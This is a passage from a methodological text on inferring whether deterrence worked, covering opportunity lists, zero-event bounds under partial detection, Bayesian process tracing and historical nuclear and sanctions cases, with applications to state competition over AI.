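Even a relevant pair has long periods when neither side would have acted anyway. *The Possibility Principle* (Mahoney and Goertz 2004) discusses how to choose negative cases, those in which the outcome under study did not occur. It recommends including a negative case only if the outcome was possible there. For example, the United States had no social revolution in 1900, but Theda Skocpol left it out of her study of revolutions, and few readers would object.

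Deciding what was possible is harder when causes vary by degree. To apply the rule, Mahoney and Goertz advise setting a threshold for each cause, often above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and lowering it if too many cases would drop out. *Appendix F*, from a book on government intervention driven by economic nationalism and geopolitical competition, set the threshold first at the median of each cause and then at the average. Both thresholds ruled out only a negligible number of cases, probably because the study had already limited its population by sector and size. *Appendix F* then took a random sample of four from the negative cases where intervention had been most likely.

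One objection in the appendix is that such thresholds are subjective. This is sound, and some statistical models are designed to avoid the problem by estimating who was at risk instead of fixing a cutoff. The other objection, that irrelevant cases do little harm because they only make a real relationship look weaker, doesn't hold for deterrence. Suppose a rival makes a move on 12 of 30 real opportunities when it faces no threat and on 6 of 30 when it does, so the threat halves the rate from 40 to 20 per cent. An analyst then adds 90 months in which the rival had no motive.

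- If all 90 fall in the period under threat, the rate there drops to 6 in 120, or 5 per cent. The threat seems to prevent seven moves in eight.
- If all 90 fall in the period without a threat, the rate there drops to 12 in 120, or 10 per cent. The threat seems to double the number of moves.

The first mistake is more tempting for a government because it makes peace seem easy to keep. A weak threat appears to have kept 114 months quiet, most of which would have been quiet without it.

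Deterrence also creates a problem that the possibility principle does not cover. If a threat is so strong that nobody can imagine the rival acting, an analyst may judge the move impossible and drop the case from the list, even though it is an example of the most successful kind of deterrence. The test should therefore be whether the move would have been possible if the rival had expected no response.

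A list that is too narrow brings back the selection effect. Collier and Mahoney, in *Selection Bias in Qualitative Research*, give the example of scholars who study only serious crises of deterrence that stopped short of all-out war. In Huth, Gelpi and Bennett's *Escalation of Great Power Disputes*, a dataset covering 1816 to 1984, each case must include a threat or military build-up by the challenger and a counterthreat by the defender. Quackenbush (2010), in *General Deterrence and International Conflict*, complained that quantitative research, with few exceptions, had studied such situations and ignored general deterrence. A study of AI competition would repeat the error if it counted only proposals that had reached a committee.

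Since any cutoff can be disputed, an analyst can draw up a strict list and a generous one and report the result for both. If deterrence looks successful only on the generous list, the extra cases probably explain the apparent success.

### Month, decision point or capability threshold

The analyst also has to choose what counts as one opportunity. Months are easy to count without inside knowledge, but a government may go half a year without considering the move. A decision point, such as a committee meeting, a budget round or the expiry of a truce, is closer to a real occasion for choice. Scheduled dates are safer to use than dates on which somebody proposed the move, because they stay on the list even if the threat deters anyone from proposing it.

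For sabotage, it may be better to count one opportunity each time a rival's AI project reaches a capability threshold, such as a level of performance or computing power. The motive to damage the project is likely to rise at that point. The relevant date is when the potential saboteur learned that the project had reached the threshold, since leaders act on what they believe about a rival's technology. Thresholds give few opportunities, and an analyst who chooses them afterwards can choose the ones that suit the argument.

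### What a run of zeros can show

Suppose a rival tampered with a country's AI data centres six times in ten years, and the country discovered every incident. The country then threatened to retaliate, and it has found no tampering in the five years since.

The past rate *r* is 0.6 incidents a year. If incidents occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of none in *t* years is exp(−*rt*). For five years this is exp(−3), or 5 per cent, so five years without an incident would be surprising if nothing had changed. For two years it is exp(−1.2), or 30 per cent, so two years without one would have been weak evidence of a change.

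This treats the past rate as exactly known, although it is estimated from six incidents. Another check avoids this assumption. If the rate never changed over the fifteen years, each incident had a ten in fifteen chance of happening before the threat, so the chance that all six did is (10/15)⁶, or about 9 per cent.

When there is no past rate to use, the analyst can estimate how high the present rate could be. If the chance of a move at each opportunity is *p*, the chance of no move in *n* independent opportunities is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting operations without complications, but only for more than 30 cases.

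If observers detect only a share *d* of moves, the bound rises to about 3/(*nd*). In the example, *n* is 60 if each month is one opportunity. The table compares full detection with a case where the country finds only 30 per cent of incidents because the rival has learned to hide its work.

| | *d* = 1 | *d* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding nothing in five years if the old rate continues | exp(−3) = 5% | exp(−0.9) = 41% |
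| Upper bound on the chance of an incident per month | 3/60 = 5% | 3/18 = 16.7% |
| The same bound as incidents per year | 0.6 | 2 |

If every incident is detected, the five quiet years are just enough to rule out the old rate of 0.6 incidents a year. If only 30 per cent are detected, the same five years can't rule out two incidents a year, which is more than three times the rate before the threat.

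The fall in detection weakens the inference more than its low level does. If the country had always found only 30 per cent of incidents, its six discoveries would imply about twenty incidents, or two a year. Had incidents continued at that rate, it would have expected to discover 0.6 a year, and the chance of finding none in five years would again be 5 per cent. But a threat of retaliation gives the rival a reason to hide its work better, so an analyst can't assume that detection stayed the same.

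An upper bound shows how high the risk could be, but a reader may also want a best guess. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5*n*), which gives 0.7 per cent a month for 60 months with full detection. They argue that 3/*n* requires too much data to show that a new medical procedure is safer than an old one. In one example, the old risk was 1 in 100 and a hospital had treated 50 patients without a preventable death. The rule of three puts the risk as high as 6 per cent, while their formula gives 0.8 per cent, which they take to suggest an improvement. Yet even at the old risk, there was about a 60 per cent chance that 50 patients would be treated without such a death. Applied to the data centres, their formula would put the rate below the old one after nine quiet months, although a gap that long had a 64 per cent chance of occurring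 without any change. The best guess is useful for planning, but a government should not cite it as evidence that its threat worked.

### When opportunities are not independent

All these formulas assume that the opportunities are independent. If the rival decides only once a year, when it approves its budget for covert operations, five years contain five opportunities, not 60. The approximation 3/*n* is too inaccurate for so few opportunities, but the exact calculation, 1 − 0.05^(1/5), gives an upper bound of 45 per cent a year. With detection at 30 per cent, there is no upper bound below 100 per cent, because a rival that tampered every year would still have a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵) of escaping discovery all five times.

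Counting days instead of months wouldn't help, because the daily bound is smaller but adds up to the same 0.6 incidents a year. Adding more pairs of states increases the number of observations, to 1,200 for twenty pairs watched for 60 months, but pairs that share a member are often not independent. *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations* illustrates this with the Second World War, where treating pairs as independent implies that Germany's conflict with Poland had nothing to do with its conflict with Britain. If Beijing decides not to restrict minerals to the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, that may likewise be one decision and not three. A truce or a summit can also stop several kinds of move at once.

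Governments tend to issue threats after a burst of incidents, and bursts often end by themselves. If all six incidents had come in the two years before the threat, the ten-year average would be a poor forecast of what would happen next. The analyst should check how the incidents were spaced. If the number of independent opportunities is uncertain, the analyst should report the bound for both the highest and the lowest plausible count.

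### What the existing datasets record

None of the standard datasets lists opportunities. The Militarized Interstate Disputes data record threats, displays and uses of military force short of war, with dates, participants and intensity, so an export ban with no military threat attached would not appear. *What Is Escalation?* (Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues, 2024) describes the data as fairly reliable but notes that they don't show why an outcome occurred or which act led to which.

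The International Crisis Behavior project has identified 496 crises since 1918. An economic act or a statement can trigger one, but the project's definition requires a heightened probability of military hostilities, so an ordinary chip rule would not qualify. Douglass and colleagues used a newer version of the dataset, which codes the sequence of statements and actions, such as ending economic cooperation or withdrawing diplomats, in 475 of these crises. They measured whether each kind of action tended to lengthen or shorten a crisis, and found support for neither classic deterrence theory nor the rival theory that threats provoke a spiral of retaliation.

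That result concerns only immediate deterrence, because Douglass and colleagues assume for simplicity that a state is already in crisis and ask whether the crisis will continue. They do not analyze the earlier move into crisis from stability, which they describe as the normal condition.

Data on economic sanctions come closer to what an analyst of AI competition needs. The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions dataset, which covers 1945 to 2005, includes threats that never led to sanctions. But it omits sanctions that a government considered and never threatened, and it ends before the current AI rivalry. Lists of cyber incidents, such as the Council on Foreign Relations' tracker of state-sponsored operations, contain only incidents that victims, investigators or governments have made public. They omit sabotage that was mistaken for a software fault and intrusions that victims kept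 quiet.

The Federal Register gives the date and text of each published American export control, but it doesn't include rejected drafts. It also misses some controls that were imposed, because the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by writing to a single company, and outsiders may learn of it only if the company discloses the letter. Sources like this can help count the moves that were made (the numerator), but the analyst has to list the opportunities to make them (the denominator) separately.

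### A table of opportunities for AI competition

The template below has a row for each of the main kinds of move, with suggestions for where to look. An actual list would contain many dated entries for each kind.

| Possible move | When a motive may arise | Evidence of means | Expected response to record | Share of moves outsiders would detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New limits on chip exports | A rival's new chip or model; a scheduled review of the rules | Legal authority, staff, control of supply | Limits on minerals | Near 1 for published rules, lower for private letters |
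| New limits on mineral exports | A new chip rule | Share of world refining | Wider chip limits or tariffs | Near 1 for published rules, lower for deliberate delays in licensing |
| Cyber sabotage of an AI project | The rival nears a capability threshold | Access to the rival's networks | Sabotage in return, sanctions | Low and uncertain |
| Physical attack on a data centre | The same, or a wider military crisis | Weapons or agents within reach | Military retaliation | Near 1 for the damage, lower for the culprit |
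| Fielding of an AI weapon | A rival tests a similar weapon | A working prototype and a budget | The rival fields its own | High for new vehicles, low for new software |
| Release of an AI model | A rival's release draws away users | A finished model and the computers to run it | An earlier release by the rival | Near 1 for public release, low for use inside the company |

The analyst adds to each dated entry the actor, the sources for motive and means, and the outcome: the actor made the move, dropped it, or chose a smaller one, or no sign of a move has appeared. Whoever judges the motive should not know the outcome, because a move that happened looks well motivated in hindsight. If two people compile the list separately, their differences can show how much it depends on judgment.

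The detection share needs its own column because it can vary even within one kind of move. When it does, the analyst can replace *nd* in the formula with the sum of the shares, so that 20 opportunities at 0.9 and 40 at 0.1 count as 22 and give a bound of about 14 per cent. The analyst can estimate the share for covert moves by taking old incidents that are now public and calculating what fraction became public within a year. This overstates detection, since some incidents never come to light. The share should be lower for recent months, because investigators have had less time to find what happened in them.

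## Searching for moves that were prepared and dropped

When an analyst first fills in a table of opportunities, most entries will show no sign of a move. In some of those cases, a government drafted or even approved a plan before dropping it. Finding such a plan makes it much less likely that the government lacked a motive or the means, and the planning papers may also record why it stopped.

### Where dropped moves leave traces

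| Source | What it can establish | Who may distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Declassified files | What officials told one another before they knew the outcome | The government that chooses what to release; officials who wrote with later readers in mind |
| Captured archives | A rival's private reasoning, which it never agreed to publish | Subordinates who told the leader what he wanted to hear; the captor, who chooses what to translate |
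| Memoirs | The reason a leader wants readers to accept | The leader |
| Budgets | That someone paid for the means, and when the money stopped | Agencies that hide secret work under other headings |
| Draft rules | The exact move, and how far it got | Drafters who ask for more than they expect to get |
| Approvals never published | That people with authority wanted the move | Officials who describe a dropped decision as pending |
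| Leaks | Recent decisions whose files are still closed | Whoever lost the argument inside the government |

Budgets and drafts are good evidence of motive and means but seldom show why a plan was dropped. Memoirs nearly always give a reason, but their authors write knowing the outcome. In 1991, for example, American commanders considered openly threatening Iraq with nuclear weapons. According to Colin Powell, then the country's most senior military officer, they gave up the idea because the political damage outweighed any military gains. His account appears in MERIP's *Nuclear Counterproliferation in the Middle East* (1995). The United States had hundreds of tactical nuclear weapons in the region, so it did not lack the means. If Powell's account is right, the threat of Iraqi retaliation was not why the commanders dropped the idea.

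The best evidence is sometimes in another country's files, because a government that wants to attack often has to ask for help. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that in the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African nuclear plant. A historian shut out of the Moscow archives could look for that request in Washington. Plans involving a partner are therefore more likely to be discovered than plans a government made alone, so known cases are not a representative sample of dropped moves.

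### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear facilities are one of the few kinds of move for which scholars have systematically collected data on dropped plans. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) compiles data on every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another state's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states are more likely to target the nuclear programme of a country they have fought before. The coefficient for past violent conflict was 2.845 (standard error 1.006), significant at the 1 per cent level. In an earlier version of the study (2009), they said that their findings challenged the view that fear of military retaliation or international condemnation deters such attacks. They concluded that states would accept considerable harm if they thought that a particular country's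 bomb would seriously threaten them.

In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran the 2010 analysis with the original data and code and obtained the same coefficient and standard error for past conflict. This confirms the calculation, but they did not test whether the result would hold under other reasonable choices of method. Rerunning the code also cannot show whether a government that "seriously considered" an attack was close to making one.

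In his survey, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars. Israel carried out the two surprise raids outside a war, on the Iraqi reactor Osiraq in 1981 and on a Syrian reactor in 2007. The survey also describes eleven plans or proposals that led to no attack, counting each pair of attacker and target once. For six of them, the survey indicates what stood in the way.

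| Would-be attacker and target | Date | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| United States, China | Early 1960s | Officials thought the military costs too high |
| United States, North Korea | 1994 | The same, followed by a diplomatic bargain |
| India, Pakistan | 1982–87 | Fear of international condemnation, among other reasons |
| United States, Syria | 2007 | Fear of a backlash against an unannounced attack |
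| Soviet Union, South Africa | 1970s | Washington did not agree to help |
| Libya, Israel | 1981 | Iraq and the Soviet Union had little interest in helping |

Expected retaliation by the target is a likely reason only in the first two cases. India feared condemnation by other countries, so its case could support a claim that outside opinion deterred it, but not that Pakistan did. The Soviet and Libyan plans stalled for lack of a partner, which suggests a lack of means. The survey gives no reason for the other five: Egypt against Israel in 1967, Pakistan against India in 1984, South Korea against North Korea in 1991, the Soviet Union against China in 1969, and American calls in the 1950s for strikes on the Soviet Union.

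*Closing the Window of Vulnerability* (2019) concludes, contrary to Fuhrmann and Kreps, that a threat of conventional retaliation is sufficient to deter the kind of strike it examines. None of the historical strikes took place when the target had made such a threat. In two further cases where a strike was especially likely but the attacker held back, it finds direct evidence that the threat was the reason.

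The two studies may reach different conclusions partly because they count different things. Suppose ten governments consider striking targets that can retaliate and one goes ahead, while ten others consider striking targets that can't retaliate and six go ahead. Anyone who counts considered and actual strikes as one outcome will find ten in each group and conclude that retaliation makes no difference. Counting them separately shows that 10 per cent of the first group went ahead, compared with 60 per cent of the second. Even this comparison leaves out governments so sure of retaliation that they never considered a strike, which is the selection Fearon placed at the first step of a crisis.

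The threat of retaliation may make strikes less common, but it isn't always enough to prevent them. Before Israel attacked Iran in 2025, its own assessments predicted heavy civilian casualties, according to 38 North's *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026). Israel attacked anyway and came under missile and drone fire.

Archival work has also complicated explanations of the American decision not to attack China's nuclear program. John F. Kennedy seriously considered force, including tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs, but by the eve of China's first test in 1964, Lyndon Johnson was president and the United States was no longer considering military options. Whitlark (2021), in *All options on the table*, used archives to compare how five American presidents and several Israeli prime ministers weighed preventive attacks, and traced the differences to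 the leaders' beliefs. A review of her earlier article on the subject, published by the scholarly network H-Diplo/ISSF, links the change before the Chinese test to optimism. If Johnson thought a Chinese bomb less dangerous than Kennedy had, a weaker motive is part of the explanation. Fear of the military consequences could still have mattered, since a president who sees less danger in a bomb will run fewer risks to stop it.

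### Leaders' own words: Korea in 1994 and Cuba in 1962

In June 1994 the South Korean president, Kim Young-sam, learned that the United States was planning to strike North Korea's nuclear facilities at Yongbyon. He summoned the American ambassador and then appealed to President Bill Clinton. He argued that war would kill countless people and ruin the economy, and that by allowing it he "would be committing a sin before history and the Korean people". He had good reason to expect a devastating response, because nearly all of South Korea is within range of the North's artillery and short-range missiles.

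38 North takes this account from Kim's memoir, in which he is proud of having talked Clinton out of the strike. One check on it is a leaked U.S. cable, which records Kim privately telling an American diplomat, fourteen years after the crisis, that everyone would have been better off if a strike had left the peninsula free of nuclear weapons. This conflicts with the pride he takes in the memoir, so he is unlikely to have said it out of vanity. Both sources still depend on Kim's memory of his own role.

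They are also better evidence about Kim than about Clinton. William Perry, the American defence secretary, later said that the United States had been prepared to risk a war to stop the North Korean programme. In October 1994 the two countries signed the Agreed Framework, which curbed the North's plutonium production and removed the immediate reason for a strike. Fear of retaliation explains why Kim opposed the attack, but Clinton made the decision not to attack, and the agreement may explain his decision just as well as fear does.

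Kim Young-sam's two successors also ruled out force, but gave different reasons. Kim Dae-jung wrote that wars take too many innocent lives and rob people of their dignity. Roh Moo-hyun thought he had to give up the military option to earn the North's trust. An analyst who knew only that three presidents in a row refused to support a strike could easily attribute all three refusals to North Korean artillery.

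A recording made before the decision is harder to reshape than a memoir. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy secretly taped his meetings. On 19 October he told his military chiefs, who wanted to bomb the Soviet missiles in Cuba, that an attack would give Moscow an excuse to take West Berlin. He then chose a naval blockade. The tape shows that he feared a specific Soviet response while the air strike was still being discussed. It doesn't show that this fear alone was enough to stop the strike, because he also worried about how allies would react and doubted that bombing would destroy every missile. Since he replaced the strike with a blockade, the episode is also a case of displacement to a smaller move.

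### A success that Soviet evidence undid

On 24 October 1973, near the end of a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev proposed to Richard Nixon that their countries jointly send forces to enforce a ceasefire. If Washington refused, he wrote, Moscow might have to consider acting alone. That night the United States put its forces around the world, including its nuclear forces, on alert. The Soviet Union sent no troops, and for years the alert looked like a clear success for deterrence.

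Soviet evidence that emerged around the end of the Cold War counted against this view. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who took notes at meetings of the Politburo, the country's ruling committee, wrote that its members had not intended to send troops and that the American alert baffled them. Lebow and Stein reached a similar conclusion in *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994), after interviewing former Soviet officials. Brezhnev had apparently meant his letter to make Washington restrain Israel. American officials had also seen that Soviet airborne divisions were on alert, but the Politburo did not plan to send them.

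A participant's notes and later interviews are weaker evidence than official minutes, and former Soviet officials had reasons to deny that an American threat had worked. But if their account is right, the alert can't have stopped an intervention, because the Soviets weren't going to intervene. General deterrence could still have worked earlier. Israelyan recalled Politburo members saying that Egypt and Syria were not worth a war with the United States, and they may have ruled out sending troops for that reason before Nixon did anything.

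The threatening side's own account can't settle whether the other side prepared a move and then dropped it. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter in a 2024 book by Fuhrmann, quotes Nixon's memoirs on his decision to send the aircraft carrier *Enterprise* to the Bay of Bengal as a display of force during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan. Nixon described this as a warning to India and the Soviet Union not to attack West Pakistan. That is good evidence of what he wanted to prevent, but we would need Indian records to find out whether India had planned such an attack.

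### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Process tracing is a way of explaining a single case by checking whether the steps that should lead from the supposed cause to the outcome happened. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera popularised names for its main tests, and two of these tests are especially useful here.

A hoop test checks for evidence that should exist if an explanation is true. If the threat of retaliation stopped a plan, the officials in charge must have known about the threat before they dropped the plan. If they learned of it a month later, the explanation is almost certainly wrong. If they knew in time, the explanation remains possible, but so do most other explanations, since officials can know about a threat and stop for some other reason.

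A smoking gun is evidence that would be very surprising if the explanation were false, such as a minute written on the day of the decision recording that the committee shelved the plan because it expected retaliation. Finding one strongly supports deterrence, but failing to find one weakens the case for it much less, because most committees don't write such minutes and most minutes stay secret.

Both tests can be described using likelihoods, where a likelihood is the chance of finding a piece of evidence if a particular explanation is true. In a hoop test, the likelihood is close to 1 under the explanation being tested, while in a smoking-gun test it is close to 0 under all the other explanations.

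Suppose an analyst initially gives deterrence a probability of 0.3. The chance that the record will show officials knew of the threat in time is 0.95 if deterrence is the true explanation and 0.5 if it is not. If the record shows they knew, the probability of deterrence rises to (0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.45. If it shows they did not, the calculation uses 0.05 and 0.5 instead, and the probability drops to about 0.04, so finding that officials did not know changes the odds far more than finding that they did.

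### An approved draft, found or not found

Suppose a government has not made an expected move, and an analyst is considering four explanations. Before searching, the analyst assigns prior probabilities of 0.4 to "no motive", 0.1 to "no means", 0.3 to "deterred" and 0.2 to "other restraint". This short example omits secret moves and bargains, but a real case would need a row for each.

The analyst then searches for an approved draft with a note that officials shelved it for fear of retaliation. If they were deterred, the chance of finding such a draft is 0.3. This could be the product of a 0.6 chance that someone recorded the decision and a 0.5 chance that the record has since become available. If they held back for another reason, the chance is 0.05, because the note would have to misstate why they shelved the draft. If they had no motive or no means, the chance is 0.01, because they would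 be unlikely to have approved a draft.

To apply Bayes' rule, the analyst multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides each product by the sum of all four. If the search succeeds, the products are 0.004, 0.001, 0.09 and 0.01, which add to 0.105. The new probability of "deterred" is 0.09 / 0.105, or about 0.86. If the search fails, the analyst uses 1 minus each likelihood instead, and the probability is 0.21 / 0.895, or about 0.23.

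| Explanation | Prior | Chance of finding the draft | After finding it | After searching and finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No motive | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| No means | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Deterred | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Other restraint | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

An empty search makes little difference because the draft would probably not have turned up even if deterrence had worked. It makes even less difference when the files are closed. If every chance of finding the draft were a tenth as large, an empty search would lower the probability of "deterred" only from 0.30 to 0.29. An analyst therefore has to report both what the search found and how good it was. Twenty years of open committee minutes with no mention of a threat are much stronger evidence than a few months of newspaper coverage with no mention of one.

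The result also depends on the priors. If the analyst had started with "deterred" at 0.1 and "no motive" at 0.6, the same draft would have raised "deterred" to only 0.64. Two people with different priors can both accept the draft and still disagree about the case. Each should publish their priors so that readers can substitute their own.

Several reports of one event may be a single piece of evidence. If a newspaper describes the draft and a retired official later confirms it in a memoir, an analyst who updates on both reports with the same likelihoods will reach a probability of 0.98. But if the official was also the newspaper's source, the memoir adds almost nothing, and the probability should stay at about 0.86.

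### How this evidence can mislead

Leaks tend to come from people who lost an internal argument, and Reuters' unnamed sources on the DeepSeek listing may be among them. Suppose the evidence in the example is such a leak, and the losing side would blame fear of retaliation whatever the true reason was. The likelihood under "other restraint" then rises from 0.05 to 0.3, the same as under "deterred", and the probability of deterrence after the leak is 0.58 instead of 0.86. The leak still makes it very likely that a move was prepared and dropped, but it doesn't help distinguish between the two explanations, because "deterred" remains one and a half times as likely as "other restraint", as it was at the start.

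A second source helps most if its interest is opposite to the first's. An official who opposed the move and would rather credit legal doubts or good judgment is more persuasive when they admit to fear of retaliation. Kim's private regret is persuasive for a similar reason.

Decision-makers may claim that they chose not to make a move when they were in fact unable to make it. George W. Bush wrote in his memoir that the US Air Force could have destroyed the Syrian reactor "no sweat" and that he declined because of the political blowback. A president might write the same thing if his generals had privately doubted the plan. Bush's claim has independent support because Israel's smaller air force heavily damaged the reactor a few months later. Without such evidence, researchers can use budgets, training records and the number of suitable weapons to determine whether a move was feasible.

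Officials can also exaggerate how ready they were to act. Once the crisis was over, Perry had nothing to lose by saying that the United States had been prepared to risk war over North Korea, and his statement makes the diplomacy that followed look like the product of strength. What he and his colleagues told Clinton in June 1994 would be better evidence.

Contingency plans cause a different error. Armed forces plan for many wars that their governments have no wish to fight, so a plan on file may be only routine work. If the search in the example had found an ordinary contingency plan with no approval and no note about retaliation, the likelihoods might be 0.2 for "no motive", 0.05 for "no means" and 0.3 for each of the other two. The probability of deterrence would then rise only from 0.30 to 0.38. The same caution would apply to a leaked military plan for attacking a rival's AI data centres.

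How far a plan went up the chain of command and what resources were committed to it usually show whether anyone intended to carry it out. A staff study that no minister asked for is weak evidence of intent. A study that a leader ordered during a crisis is stronger evidence, and money spent or forces moved specifically for the operation are stronger still. Fuhrmann reports that Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta and that India called it off at the "last minute". Her approval leaves little doubt about the motive, so the analyst needs to find out what changed her mind. For Egypt's plans to destroy the Israeli reactor at Dimona in 1967, the analyst would first have to find out whether any political leader had intended to use them.

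## Comparing situations in which the threat differs

A plan with a note explaining why officials dropped it can settle a single case, but most such papers stay closed for decades. Without them, an analyst can compare situations that are similar except in the strength of the threat. If escalations are rarer where the threat is stronger, and nothing else differs, the threat is the likely reason. In practice something else nearly always differs, and four research designs are meant to address this.

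### Actors more and less exposed to the response

American sanctions would do more harm to a country that trades heavily with the United States and hosts American troops than to a country that does neither. If the prospect of sanctions deters countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes, those that depend more on the United States should start fewer.

The record of imposed sanctions looks poor. Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb* (2018) covers 22 cases in which the United States sanctioned an existing nuclear programme. Only three succeeded (14 per cent), as Fuhrmann notes in his review of the book for *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). The failures include South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea.

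Miller (not the scholar who described dyad-year models) had explained the low success rate of sanctions in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014). In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible. Leaders who depended on the United States could now foresee that a nuclear weapons programme would bring sanctions, and didn't start one. Only insulated regimes still started programmes, so sanctions fell on the countries they hurt least. This is an example of Fearon's selection effect at the first step of a crisis.

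Miller tested the argument on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, measuring dependence on the United States by trade, aid and American troops. Dependent states became less likely to seek the bomb once the sanctions policy began. His doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and Nuclear Proliferation* (Miller 2014), attributes most of the worldwide decline in new nuclear weapons programmes to this effect. *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile written when he finished the thesis, reports that nearly a dozen countries started a programme between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple had done so since.

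The change over time matters because dependent countries differ from others in many ways. Bell et al. (2023) list the tools Washington has used against proliferation, including alliances, troop deployments, civilian nuclear cooperation, sabotage and threats of preventive war. Several of these tools affect the same countries. An ally that would lose American troops under sanctions is also protected by those troops, so it has less need for a bomb. But that protection existed before 1976, so it can't by itself explain why dependence began to matter more afterwards.

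Other things also changed in those years. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and Fuhrmann points out that a statistical model would struggle to separate its effect from that of the sanctions laws. Another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, adds that the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the mid-1970s. Miller replied that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, so the treaty alone had not been enough. He also argued that the suppliers' controls should have slowed every country, yet no state firmly aligned with the United States had started a programme since the late 1970s, while several others had. His point about the suppliers is more persuasive than his point about the treaty, because six years is a short time for a treaty to change states' behaviour and several of the countries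 of most concern had not yet ratified it.

However, the numbers are small. South Korea and Taiwan both started programmes between 1960 and 1976. If aligned states had been equally likely to start one in any year from 1960 to 2018, each start would have had a 17 in 59 chance of falling before 1977, and there would have been about an 8 per cent chance that both did. The drop among close allies is suggestive, but it is not enough to support Miller's case without the wider sample.

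His theory also predicts something harder to explain away, which is that sanctions should work against a running programme if its leaders did not expect them. South Korea and Taiwan had started their programmes before the laws passed, and both gave up under American pressure. Carnegie Endowment (2023) observes that Washington has not had to sanction a partner government for pursuing nuclear weapons since India and Pakistan tested theirs in 1998. Someone who studied only imposed sanctions would therefore have no recent case involving a partner government, where Miller thinks the threat works best.

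Countries partly choose how exposed they are, which weakens this design. *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds* (Miller and Narang, 2018) reports that North Korea deliberately picked a reactor that ran on natural uranium and needed no heavy water, which reduced its reliance on foreign supplies. A government that has decided on a move may first protect itself against the response. Its low exposure then results from its intention to act, and the comparison will overstate how much exposure deters.

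Exposure also deters a country only if it can escape the penalty by holding back. Miller co-wrote a commentary for CNAS (2019), an American think tank, warning that Washington had repeatedly punished adversaries even after they limited their nuclear programmes. A country that expects the same treatment may have little reason to hold back, even if it is highly exposed.

Miller conceded to Macdonald that there is little evidence about what the targets were thinking. She suggested that Taiwan may have believed the early American threats but carried on because it expected to lose American support anyway, or thought it could hide the work. Only Taiwanese records could show which explanation is right.

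An analyst of AI competition could prove little by testing whether governments that depend more on Chinese minerals adopt fewer controls on chip-making equipment. There are only three main governments to compare, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, and they consult one another.

### The same actors before and after the threat changes

Following the same actors over time removes the fixed differences between them from the comparison. The analyst still has to find a threat that changed for a reason unrelated to the actors' motive. A good example comes from police research.

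On 18 July 1994 a bomb destroyed the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires and killed 85 people. A week later the government posted police at Jewish and Muslim buildings throughout Argentina, which put police on some city blocks for a reason unrelated to ordinary crime. *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (2004), by the economists Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky, followed car thefts on 876 blocks in three neighbourhoods from April to December 1994. Thirty-seven of the blocks contained a protected Jewish institution.

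They compared the change in thefts on protected blocks with the change on blocks more than two streets away. This comparison, called difference-in-differences, removes changes that affected the whole area, such as a citywide rise in theft. Thefts on protected blocks fell by about 0.08 per block per month, or roughly 75 per cent, relative to the others.

Police normally go where crime is high, so a simple comparison can make them look useless or even harmful. Comparisons of threats between states have the same problem, because governments make threats where they expect trouble. In Buenos Aires, police were sent to particular blocks because of the bombing rather than because of local crime, and a car on a guarded block was presumably as tempting to a thief as it had been before the bombing.

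The estimate still depends on few events. A reduction of 0.08 thefts per block per month, across 37 blocks from August to December, amounts to about 15 fewer thefts. Those thefts may have moved elsewhere. Di Tella and Schargrodsky found no appreciable change one or two blocks away, but a later reanalysis by John Donohue, Daniel Ho and Patrick Leahy argued that the data were consistent with displacement. If all 15 thefts had moved to the other 839 blocks, they would have added less than 0.004 thefts per block per month, or about 3 per cent of the usual rate, which would be very hard to detect.

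Threats between states rarely change by accident. The pause in US listings of Chinese companies in 2025–26, for example, coincided with a trade deal. A better test would be the opening of a refinery outside China on a date fixed years earlier, which would weaken Beijing's threat without changing Washington's reasons for listing a company.

Even then, officials would know about the change in advance, unlike the thieves in Buenos Aires. If they held back a listing for six months until the refinery opened, the months before would be unusually quiet and the months after unusually busy, and a simple comparison would exaggerate the deterrent effect. The analyst should therefore also compare the period after the opening with one before anyone knew the date.

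### Smaller moves in place of larger ones

Displacement can also be evidence of deterrence. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found in a 1993 study that after American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell but other kinds of hostage-taking increased. The same can happen between states, which affects how analysts should interpret "grey-zone" conflict (hostile activity short of open war, such as cyberattacks or the use of soldiers without insignia).

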